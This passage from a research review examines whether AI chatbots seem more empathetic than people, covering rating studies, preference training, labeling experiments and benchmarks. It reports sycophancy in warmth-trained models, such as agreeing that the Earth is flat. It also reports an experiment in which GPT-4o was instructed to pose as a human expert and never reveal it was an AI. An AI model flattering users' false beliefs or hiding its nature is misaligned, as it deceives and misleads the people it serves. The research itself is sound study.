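A question mark means the move is optional, and a plus sign means the moves in brackets appear one or more times in any order. A typical reply might say sorry, paraphrase and validate, add some encouragement, and then give advice and information. The full template, which repeats the later steps and allows for reappraisal, fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the freelancers'. Some of the freelancers may have learned the same approach in their psychology training, and the researchers couldn't rule out that a few had used AI.

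To check that they hadn't tailored the template to one set of replies, Gueorguieva and colleagues tried it on answers to 1,000 other Reddit posts. It fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models, including GPT-4o, but only 6% of the top-rated human comments. Redditors often talked about themselves instead, and 68% of the comments mentioned a similar experience.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models get high ratings because they have learned a template people like. This is plausible, but their study only describes the replies and doesn't show that rewriting a human reply to fit the template would raise its rating. Consistency may matter more than the template itself. In the first set of replies, the moves that were common among the freelancers were also common among the models, but the freelancers varied more in how many different moves they used. A model that reliably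 paraphrases and validates will seldom write a curt or careless reply, and that alone would raise its average rating.

Word choice may also contribute. Sidik reports that GPT-4 tended to write "perhaps" where people wrote "maybe", and often used words such as "dedication" and "boundaries". Amit Goldenberg, one of the psychologists behind the reappraisal project, suspects that people take sophisticated language as a sign that someone is reliable. Li and colleagues found that certain differences in language were correlated with higher ratings, but they didn't test whether changing the words would change the ratings.

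### What validation adds

One experiment isolated the effect of validation. In *Managing Anger*, a 2025 working paper, Li and Shih asked 1,208 American workers to recall something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it in a chat. GPT-4o wrote every reply. It offered all participants reappraisals, and for half of them it also named their emotion, called it legitimate and claimed to share it. Messages were limited to 300 characters, so any effect of validation couldn't come simply from much longer messages.

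Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to an expert named Emily Carter. The table shows how far their anger fell on a 7-point scale, from an average of 5.3 before the chat, and how well they thought the chat had helped them control it, also out of 7:

| Supposed partner | Messages | Fall in anger | Perceived success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.4 |
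| AI | Reappraisal and validation | 1.18 | 3.8 |
| Human expert | Reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| Human expert | Reappraisal and validation | 1.49 | 4.3 |

Validation reduced anger by about an extra quarter of a point, whoever participants thought they were talking to. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* attributes the largest drop in anger to a human, but AI wrote all the messages. The experiment compared two styles of AI writing under two labels, so it can't show how much a real expert would have reduced anger.

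The quarter-point effect was modest, a little under 0.2 standard deviations. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, validation made no significant difference to negative feelings in general. Li and Shih's prompt also had GPT-4o say things like "I feel concerned too" and use exclamation marks to show that it shared the emotion. Some of the benefit may come from this claim to have feelings, or from the livelier style, rather than from having one's anger acknowledged.

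People may also tire of a chatbot that keeps using the same set of moves. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a move in one supportive message reappeared in the next. Moves reappeared 27% of the time for people and 50% to 56% of the time for three older models, including GPT-4. Users were less willing to return to conversations with more repetition, though the link was weak. Raters who see only one reply can't notice the repetition, so single-reply studies probably overrate the models.

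### Can raters recognize empathy?

The ratings could also be high because the raters are easy to please. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts, a larger group of online crowdworkers and three language models judge 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

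kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. Even the experts disagreed with each other about 40% as much as they would have by chance. They agreed most on visible behavior, such as asking questions or giving advice, and often least on whether a reply showed understanding.

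Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter answered someone's troubles with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

Laypeople's generosity would give chatbots a lead only if it favored AI writing, because generosity to all replies would raise the human scores too. The comparisons in medicine show no consistent pattern of such favor. Patients rated the chatbot higher than clinicians did in the thyroid study, but lower in the Chinese cancer study.

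Howcroft and colleagues report that in the study of questions about lupus, rheumatologists rated GPT-4's Chinese replies 0.48 points out of 10 higher than the human specialists' replies, while patients' ratings did not differ significantly. In English, patients rated GPT-4's replies 1.32 points higher, while rheumatologists' ratings did not differ significantly. Experts therefore don't reliably rate AI replies lower than laypeople do.

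It also isn't clear that experts are the best judges of empathy. For some of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had received the support. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings agreed with the recipients' more closely (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may simply have been polite. But a layperson's impression may be a better guide than an expert's checklist to whether someone will feel understood.

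Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that people used the rating scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. The finding that raters place chatbots ahead is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the share of replies that are "empathetic".

### How training can reward warmth

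Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices, usually with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%, and it increases as A's score rises above B's. Developers then adjust the chatbot to write replies with higher scores. The scores reflect which replies people chose, not why. If people tend to pick replies that validate feelings, validation will raise the score, even when the reply is wrong or misses what was bothering the person.

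This procedure closely resembles an empathy study, in which people also read replies to someone else's message and say which they like. Chatbots have in effect been trained for the test, whereas no medical school trains doctors on thousands of ratings of their written messages. This may best explain why models use the same well-liked techniques so consistently. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the empathy studies compared a model before and after preference training.

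There is direct evidence that a little training can make a model sound warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. According to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o was told to keep every fact but add reassurance, validate the user's feelings, and write as if to a trusted friend. The researchers then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Training a model only to copy examples is simpler than preference training.

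Once the models had been trained on the data twice, people found them warmer. Their replies also got shorter, from an average of 877 characters to 734, which is further evidence that a reply doesn't have to be long to seem warm.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

The warmer models were less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In their main analysis, warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example from the study, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

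To test whether warmth was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and four of the five did as well as the originals on MMLU, an academic exam, so the training hadn't damaged their abilities in general. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

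Shi and colleagues published a direct reply in October 2026. They argue that the problem is retraining on chat conversations that look nothing like the test questions, whatever the tone. To show this, they trained three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the change in percentage points on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

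| Model | Replies in training | General knowledge | Misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

On average, the models lost 6.3 points after retraining on the original replies and 5.9 after retraining on the warm ones. Retraining alone can therefore reduce small models' factual accuracy by as much as the drop that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth.

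The reply is less convincing about larger models and about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three larger models to reply coldly as a comparison, and this did little or no harm. But a cold style isn't a neutral control, since practice at being blunt may have offset some of the damage. Training large models on the original replies would settle the matter, but nobody has done it yet. On sycophancy, Shi and colleagues' models already gave in to the user on more than 93% of the test questions before retraining, so the test could hardly show an increase.

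Some of Shi and colleagues' other results support the original concern. When the training data resembled the test questions, training on uniformly warm replies reduced factual accuracy only slightly. But all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they stick to what they believe under pressure. Models trained to adjust their tone to the topic did better on this test than the uniformly warm ones. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, Shi and colleagues also rewarded empathy directly, which is closer to preference training. The model became more empathetic, but its honesty and recall of facts got worse.

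Both teams' results imply that an empathetic tone is separate from accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, retraining on the original replies lowered Llama's empathy score on mental health questions from 3.47 to 3.25, while retraining on warm versions of those replies raised it to 4.28. The warm model had no more information about the topics in the table than the other one, so a change of style alone can greatly raise a model's empathy rating.

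Newer models still don't combine warmth with honesty easily. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in long conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but, except for Grok 4.6, rarely cold. Instructing them to stick to the facts made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven more likely, often much more likely, to withhold validation that the user deserved.

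## Do people feel better supported by AI, and does it matter that they know?

Most of the empathy ratings described so far came from people judging replies to somebody else. Recipients also tend to rate AI replies at least as highly as replies from human strangers. But the same reply comforts people less when they believe an AI wrote it, and most people would rather hear from a person.

### What helps besides kind words

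Psychologists at the universities of Manchester and Durham ran five studies with 1,233 participants and published them in the journal *Emotion* in July 2026. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human participants wrote comforting messages for people in everyday scenarios, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. When the scenario involved anger or fear, people found the AI messages more supportive and felt better after reading them, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). For sadness, the AI and human messages worked equally well.

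The most important factor was whether a message gave people something specific to do, such as a breathing exercise, a way to rethink the situation step by step, or a practical next move. Such advice helped whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the AI gave it more often. A person might suggest a walk or a cup of tea, while a chatbot would typically explain a technique. An earlier version of the paper, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, concludes that the AI's advantage seems to be limited to such advice. If so, people could catch up just by being more specific.

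Acknowledging people's feelings, on the other hand, made no difference to how helpful they found the messages. This seems to contradict the chat experiment with angry workers, in which validation reduced anger. But that effect was a little under 0.2 standard deviations, in a study of 1,208 people. The Manchester and Durham experiment on validation had 196 participants. If half of them read messages with validation and half without, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14 standard deviations:

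√(1/98 + 1/98) ≈ 0.14

The difference would then have to be about 0.28 to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2.

The researchers didn't tell participants who had written the messages, though many guessed correctly. In the studies where AI messages had the advantage, participants who guessed correctly benefited at least as much as those who didn't. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that knowing the source is harmless. A detailed, fluent message is probably both easier to recognize as AI and more likely to help, which could hide any harm from recognizing it. To measure that harm, researchers have to control what each participant believes about who wrote the message.

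### Separating the words from their source

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak studied replies to people's real problems. Participants recorded themselves describing a complex situation they were dealing with, such as losing a job or caring for an injured partner. Some then got a reply from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and others got one from another participant, who had been asked to make them feel understood. The researchers kept the human and AI replies to a similar length.

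They also told some participants that the reply came from Bing Chat and others that it came from a person, whether or not this was true. This produced four groups, one for each combination of true and stated author. Comparing AI and human replies under the same label shows the effect of the words, and comparing the same kind of reply under different labels shows the effect of the stated source.

Participants rated how heard they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. A statistics course's website, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, gives the averages from a re-analysis of data from 455 participants. AI-written replies averaged 5.74 and human-written ones 5.17. Replies with a human label averaged 5.81 and those with an AI label 5.13. The label made almost exactly the same difference whoever had really written the reply, so we can add the two effects to compare an honestly labeled AI reply with an honestly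 labeled human one:

effect of AI wording = 5.74 − 5.17 = +0.57

effect of AI label = 5.13 − 5.81 = −0.68

honest AI reply − honest human reply ≈ 0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11

The AI's better wording and the penalty for being an AI roughly cancelled out. The table compares each group with the people who got a human reply and knew it, in standard deviations:

| True author | Stated author | Feeling heard, compared with an honest human reply |
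|---|---|---|
| AI | Human | +0.45 |
| Human | Human | 0 |
| AI | AI | −0.08 |
| Human | AI | −0.51 |

The confidence interval for the difference between the honest AI reply and the honest human one runs from −0.34 to +0.20, so the AI reply could be somewhat worse or slightly better.

The AI label lowered participants' sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points, but it lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. People who believed they were reading an AI's reply still largely accepted that it had understood the facts.

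In this experiment, the researchers also compared Bing Chat's estimates of people's emotions with what those people reported feeling, a check that the emotional intelligence tests lack. Participants rated how strongly they felt six emotions, and Bing Chat estimated those ratings from their descriptions. For one mother, who was considering sending her son to live with his father, its estimates were off by an average of 0.83 points on a 7-point scale. The course's summary describes the chatbot's accuracy as high. Because these estimates could be checked, they are better evidence of cognitive empathy than a high rating for a warm reply.

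The Bing Chat replies offered more emotional support than the human ones but fewer practical suggestions, and Yin and her co-authors suspect that suggestions are less effective at making people feel heard. In the Manchester and Durham studies, practical suggestions helped most. Those studies used newer models, but they also measured whether people's emotions improved, which is different from feeling heard because someone can feel fully understood and still be just as anxious as before.

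### What does the AI label take away?

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional experiences and received replies written by AI. The researchers varied only whether a reply was labelled as human or AI. Participants who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. Because AI wrote all the replies, the studies measure only how much it matters to people who they think is writing, and can't show whether people or AI write better replies.

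One of the studies tested whether the label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. The researchers prompted the AI to emphasize understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person's well-being. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that emphasized understanding almost the same under both labels, but they rated replies about sharing feelings or caring higher when these seemed to come from a person. People seem willing to believe that a machine understands them but not that it cares, which fits the Bing Chat results, where the label reduced connection more than perceived accuracy.

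People also wanted a human's attention for its own sake. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that when Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a person, many participants chose to wait, and some were willing to wait days or weeks. Those who chose to wait expected a person to understand them better, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some participants even chose to wait for a person who would read about their experience but send no reply, a choice that the quality of the writing can't explain.

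An AI label can also help, though. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of small humiliations, such as rude remarks and social slights, with 3,341 employed Americans. People worried less about being judged when they believed their support came from an AI rather than a coworker or a stranger, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so its replies exceeded their expectations more than human replies did, which made the support seem more effective. Four of the studies used real exchanges with a person or an AI.

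These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Rubin and colleagues. Someone who has just been made to look foolish may mainly want not to be judged, so a machine's indifference helps. The same indifference could make it a poor source of support for someone who is grieving or lonely. Raveendhran and Foulk caution that they studied only minor incidents and measured the effects immediately afterwards.

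### Which would people choose?

Researchers decided which reply people got in all the labeling experiments, but Wenger and colleagues let people choose and always told them the truth about the source. For each of the 20 imagined scenes in the first two studies, such as the father's sudden death, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The third study used 16 scenes, half of them happy, and better human replies, some written by crisis responders and the others picked by the researchers for their quality.

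In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI to respond to each, knowing they would get replies to two of them. Where possible, the researchers picked one situation where the participant had chosen a human and one where they had chosen the AI. A stranger recruited online answered the first, and ChatGPT-4o answered the second.

| Study | Participants | Human chosen, % of choices | Participants who mostly chose AI, % | AI's lead in ratings, on a 7-point scale |
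|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined scenes | 152 adults | 57 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined scenes | 196 students | 58 | 16 | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined scenes, better human replies | 195 students | 62 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 4. Own experiences | 148 adults | 58 | 26 | 0.26 |

The last column gives the empathy rating, except in the first study, where it combines empathy with feeling comforted, validated and connected to the responder. Wenger and colleagues call the pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox" because people preferred human replies but thought the AI's were better.

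The preference for human replies is consistent but modest. Choosing the human 57% of the time over 20 choices means about 11 human replies and 9 AI replies, compared with 10 of each for someone with no preference. In the fourth study, only 48% of participants chose a human for most of their own experiences, while 26% mostly chose the AI and 26% split their choices evenly. These figures may understate how strongly people prefer humans, because participants lost nothing by trying the other deck and some were probably curious. Choosing an AI for one reply out of 20 is also a much smaller commitment than confiding in one regularly.

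The ratings may also overstate how well the AI did. The fourth study compares ratings only from the 119 people who rated one reply of each kind, which excludes anyone who refused the AI every time. Those 119 rated the AI on a problem for which they had wanted an AI. This may partly explain why honestly labeled AI replies were rated higher than human ones here but only equal to them in the Bing Chat experiment, although ChatGPT-4o is also a better model. Ovsyannikova and colleagues, who assigned the replies themselves, also found that AI replies kept a lead when honestly labeled, though a smaller one.

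This may be less of a paradox than the name suggests. A person can think a stranger's message is worse written than an AI's and still be glad that a human sent it. When the human replies were good, the AI's replies did not reliably seem more authentic or make people feel more connected to the responder. The human replies also came from strangers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says he might accept less empathetic words from someone he knows really well.

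### Does empathy have to cost something?

The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the studies by Rubin and colleagues, argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. On this view, much of the value of empathy comes from the time and effort it takes. A friend who listens to you for an hour shows that you matter to them by giving you time and emotional energy they could have used for something else. A chatbot gives up nothing and would express the same concern for anyone, so its kind words can't show that you matter to it.

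In the University of Manchester announcement, Sarah Walker, a co-author of the Manchester and Durham study, makes a similar point about advice. A friend who suggests a walk often comes along, while an AI can only suggest it.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the recipient, arguing that a message that leaves someone feeling understood and less alone does them good, regardless of the effort it took to produce. People get tired of giving empathy, avoid giving it to strangers, and give more of it to members of their own group. ChatGPT didn't show these tendencies in the researchers' informal tests. Many people also have nobody to turn to and may get no sympathy at all without a chatbot.

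Wenger and colleagues tested part of Perry's argument by asking participants how much effort the responder had put into each reply. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic and made people feel more heard, and this link was usually stronger for human replies. These results support Perry, but in all four studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or taken a long, careful reply as a sign of hard work. Either way, a reply can seem to have taken more or less effort than anyone put into it, so a tired friend's short, sincere reply may not convey much effort.

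The people who waited for a silent human reader are better evidence for Perry's view, because they received only someone's time, with no reply. This shows that many people value human attention, but it doesn't show that support without it is worthless. Bing Chat's replies, when labeled as AI, made people feel about as heard as a stranger's did. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings benefited people equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

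The two sides now agree on most of the facts. Perry and Michael Inzlicht, the lead author of the essay in praise of empathic AI, co-wrote the 2026 review *AI-Generated Empathy*. It reports that AI wording and AI labels have opposing effects, and that people still prefer human empathy even if they sometimes have to wait for it. The remaining dispute is about what makes empathy valuable, which more ratings won't settle. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the giver. A parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts that it is genuine, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists.

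That argument is also a problem for anyone who judges empathy only by how the recipient feels. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that unconditional sympathy could encourage harmful behavior, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. They also worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will be disappointed by the more limited sympathy their friends can offer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong, another co-author of the review, adds that people who always turn to an AI for comfort may not learn to handle problems themselves. A good case for AI support therefore needs evidence that people are better off later, which ratings collected minutes after reading a message can't provide.

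### What if nobody mentions the AI?

In the Bing Chat experiment, people felt most heard when an AI wrote the reply but they believed a person had. These replies made people feel more heard than correctly labeled human replies did, by 0.45 standard deviations, and more than correctly labeled AI replies did, by 0.52. Anyone who wants only to make people feel heard therefore has a reason to use AI and hide it. Even a reply disclosed as partly AI may seem less empathetic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled "human + AI" as 0.26 standard deviations less empathetic than the same advice labeled as human, almost the same drop as for advice labeled as AI alone (0.27).

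Li and Shih told some of the angry workers in their experiment that they were talking to a human expert named Emily Carter, who was actually GPT-4o. They gave her a made-up LinkedIn profile with an AI-generated photograph. They sent GPT-4o's replies after 30 to 50 seconds, as if someone were typing, and instructed it to make a typo in one of every five and never to reveal that it was an AI. Even so, 87 people, about one in eight of those told they were talking to a human, didn't believe it. Li and Shih left them out of the analysis but didn't remove similarly skeptical people from the groups who knew they were talking to an AI, which may have exaggerated the benefit of the human label.

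Inzlicht and colleagues welcome empathetic AI but call using it without transparency "dishonest and manipulative". They object that such a system works only because people are mistaken about what they are dealing with. Using it this way fits the definition of manipulation as influence by deception, even if the person feels better.

Covert use of AI can also hurt people who write their own messages. Rubin and colleagues found that when participants suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they found it less empathetic and supportive. In the Bing Chat experiment, human replies falsely labeled as AI did worst. If people come to assume that a chatbot might have written any thoughtful message, sincere ones will comfort them less.

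Accurately labeling a reply as AI-written weakens its emotional effect but doesn't eliminate it. People who knew they were reading Bing Chat's reply still felt about as heard as those who knew they were reading a person's. Labels may do even less to reduce the effect of arguments. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the messages still persuaded people when labeled as AI.

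### Will the label matter less as people get used to AI?

Nearly a quarter of American adults already seek emotional support from AI, according to surveys cited by the Association for Psychological Science. Inzlicht and colleagues point to evidence that people become more open to an AI's advice after good experiences with it. If the penalty comes mainly from unfamiliarity, it should shrink as people gain experience with AI.

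The evidence on empathy doesn't clearly show that the penalty for labeling a message as AI-written shrinks as people gain experience with AI. Cameron says in the Penn State interview that frequent AI users were no more willing than others to choose an AI's empathy. In the Manchester and Durham studies, people who correctly guessed that an AI had written their message benefited just as much, but they hadn't seen a label. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the same labeling experiment over several years or follow the same people as they gain experience.

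Part of the penalty may also last. Good replies should change the minds of people who mark AI down because they doubt that it can write well, but not of those who mark it down because they think nobody on the other end cares about them. Familiarity could also remove one of AI's advantages. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people were impressed partly because they had expected so little empathy from a machine, and warn that those expectations may change.

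## Do the advantages hold up in live conversation?

Live conversation requires skills that ratings of single replies can't measure. People hint at feelings or hide them. They mention something important in passing and expect the listener to remember it later. When they reject advice, a good listener tries something else. Sometimes more comfort is the wrong response, because the person is mistaken, wants something they shouldn't have or needs a push to act.

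Researchers tested many of these skills in 2026, but few of the tests were fully live. In some, a model read a recorded chat and continued it or predicted what the user wanted. In others, a second AI played the user. Even when real people talked to a chatbot, researchers rarely had a human professional hold the same conversation for comparison.

### Feelings that people don't state

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* tests nine models on FACET, a benchmark of 480 items in English and Chinese. In one part, models read a short dialogue and pick the emotion behind the last line from 62 labels. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and she says that he and his ex seem to be having such a nice time that perhaps she should keep out of the way. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

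In English, GPT-5 picked the right label 60% of the time when speakers described their feelings openly, but only 32% of the time when they hid them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on hidden emotions in English, at 38%. Both models scored about 57% on hidden emotions in Chinese.

The models often mistook resistance for hurt. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the colleague's emotion as grievance, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. The mistake would matter in a real conversation because a model might offer comfort to someone who is pushing back and wants an answer.

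Still, 38% is better than it looks, because guessing among 62 labels would be right less than 2% of the time. The list also includes annoyance, irritability, resentment and frustration, so a model can interpret Mary's feelings quite well and still pick a label that gets no credit. The researchers chose the labels partly for their relevance to how people express emotion in Chinese, and some of the English lines read like translations. Since no people took the test, we can't tell whether they would do better.

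### Recognizing a feeling and responding to it

FACET also has models write supportive replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the judge, comparing two models' replies at a time without being told who wrote them. The researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A model gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses, and beating a strong opponent is worth more than beating a weak one. In standard Elo, the ratings translate into odds like this:

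P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. FACET uses a variant in which clear wins count for more than narrow ones, so its ratings give the order of the models better than they give exact odds. The table compares them with the share of questions each model got right on recognizing and reasoning about emotions:

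| Model | Questions right, English (%) | Reply rating, English | Questions right, Chinese (%) | Reply rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 1,041 (7th) | 64 | 1,088 (3rd) |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 949 (8th) | 63 | 825 (9th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 1,079 (6th) | 58 | 994 (7th) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50 | 1,080 (5th) | 54 | 1,252 (1st) |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 1,089 (4th) | 58 | 975 (8th) |
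| Kimi K2 | 47 | 1,263 (1st) | 52 | 1,214 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 1,164 (2nd) | 56 | 1,054 (4th) |
| GLM-4.5 | 44 | 1,150 (3rd) | 47 | 997 (5th) |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 | 891 (9th) | 47 | 996 (6th) |

GPT-5 ranked second on the questions in both languages, but its replies ranked eighth and ninth. One user had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

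GPT-5's low rank partly reflects how the researchers set up the contest. A reply of more than 300 English words had to be clearly better to win. The researchers also chose Gemini as the judge partly because it was good at spotting stiff, formulaic writing, even though GPT-5's judgments agreed slightly more with those of human psychologists overall. In English, GPT-5 came last for natural expression but second for helping users cope, which may be what someone in trouble needs most.

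Elo ratings are also relative, so they could stay the same even if all nine models became twice as good. The comparison included no human-written replies, so the ratings can't show whether GPT-5 comforts people worse than a person would. Most of the "dialogues" consist of one message and one reply, so they leave out much of what makes conversation hard.

*HEART* (2026) had 12 people and 16 models write the supporter's next message in 300 emotional support conversations. In comparisons between a human and a model, raters preferred the model's message 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8%, with the rest tied. Leaving out ties, the models won 57% of the time. That is well below the 74% in the experiment with the Toronto crisis responders, though the writers, models and raters all differed.

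The best of the 12 human writers placed above half of the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview. People did better at reframing a problem, naming tension and changing their tone, especially in conversations where the person seeking help pushed back. The models stuck more closely to one template. But each response was a single message added to a fixed history, so nobody saw how the other person would have responded to it.

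*HEART* also ranks GPT-5 first of 16 models, while another benchmark of supportive replies places the same model at the opposite end of its ranking. Neither rank alone is therefore strong evidence of how supportive GPT-5's replies are.

### Predicting what a person wants to hear

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) judged replies by what the user wanted. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money or friends. Afterwards they went through each conversation turn by turn, marking how their mood had changed, what the chatbot had done and what they would have liked it to do. They also read a second reply the chatbot had written based on those wishes, wrote their own ideal reply, and compared both with the original.

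Eleven other models, some from the same families, then predicted these judgments from the conversations. None did better than Claude Opus 4.7, which picked the user's preferred reply from a pair 64.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Five models ranked the three replies slightly worse than chance on average. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

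A model that orders two of the three pairs of replies as the user did and reverses the third scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, which is about what Opus 4.7 averaged. GPT-5.4 averaged −0.14, so it reversed more pairs than it matched. Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.02) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.03) scored only slightly below chance. The clearly negative scores may reflect a preference for polished AI writing over the user's own reply, which was one of the three. Ten of the eleven models also favored their own drafts over the users' ideal replies.

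Working out from a transcript what a stranger wants to hear is hard for people too, so the models' results don't necessarily mean they are bad at reading people. When three human annotators tried the same task on seven of the conversations, one picked the preferred reply 50% of the time and the best did so 72% of the time. Three annotators are too few to show whether an average person would beat Opus 4.7.

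Doing well on one task also didn't guarantee doing well on the other. Opus 4.7 was best at picking the preferred reply but worst at answering yes-or-no questions about what the user wanted the chatbot to do, such as whether it should have offered advice. Mistral Large was best at those questions but middling at picking replies.

The models' accuracy at describing the chatbot's behavior fell from 87% in the first third of a conversation to 83% in the last third, a small drop that tests of single replies can't detect. The models were also much worse at tracking the moods of participants with a mental health diagnosis. This would be worrying if it holds generally, since those are the people most likely to seek support. But only five participants had a diagnosis, so a few people who express themselves unusually could explain the difference.

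### When comfort isn't enough

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, tested 15 models in full conversations, with another AI playing the user. The simulated user has two hidden scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for how willing they are to trust and engage with the model. Both change after every message. Each scenario also has a realistic target and a point of failure for each score, and the result depends on how far the user has moved toward one or the other:

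toward the target: progress = (end − start) / (target − start)

toward failure: progress = −(end − start) / (failure − start)

Suppose a customer demands something the model must refuse, and ends up a little calmer but trusting the model less. Their anger starts at 80, with a target of 40, and ends at 65, which gives (65 − 80) / (40 − 80), or +0.375. Their trust starts at 20, with failure at 0, and ends at 15, which gives −(15 − 20) / (0 − 20), or −0.25. The average is about +0.06, or +6 on the scale in the table below.

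| Model | Comforting | Repairing trust after a mistake | Building rapport | Holding a boundary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +57 | +18 | +44 | −15 | +23 |
| GPT-5.4 | +49 | +15 | +42 | −10 | +21 |
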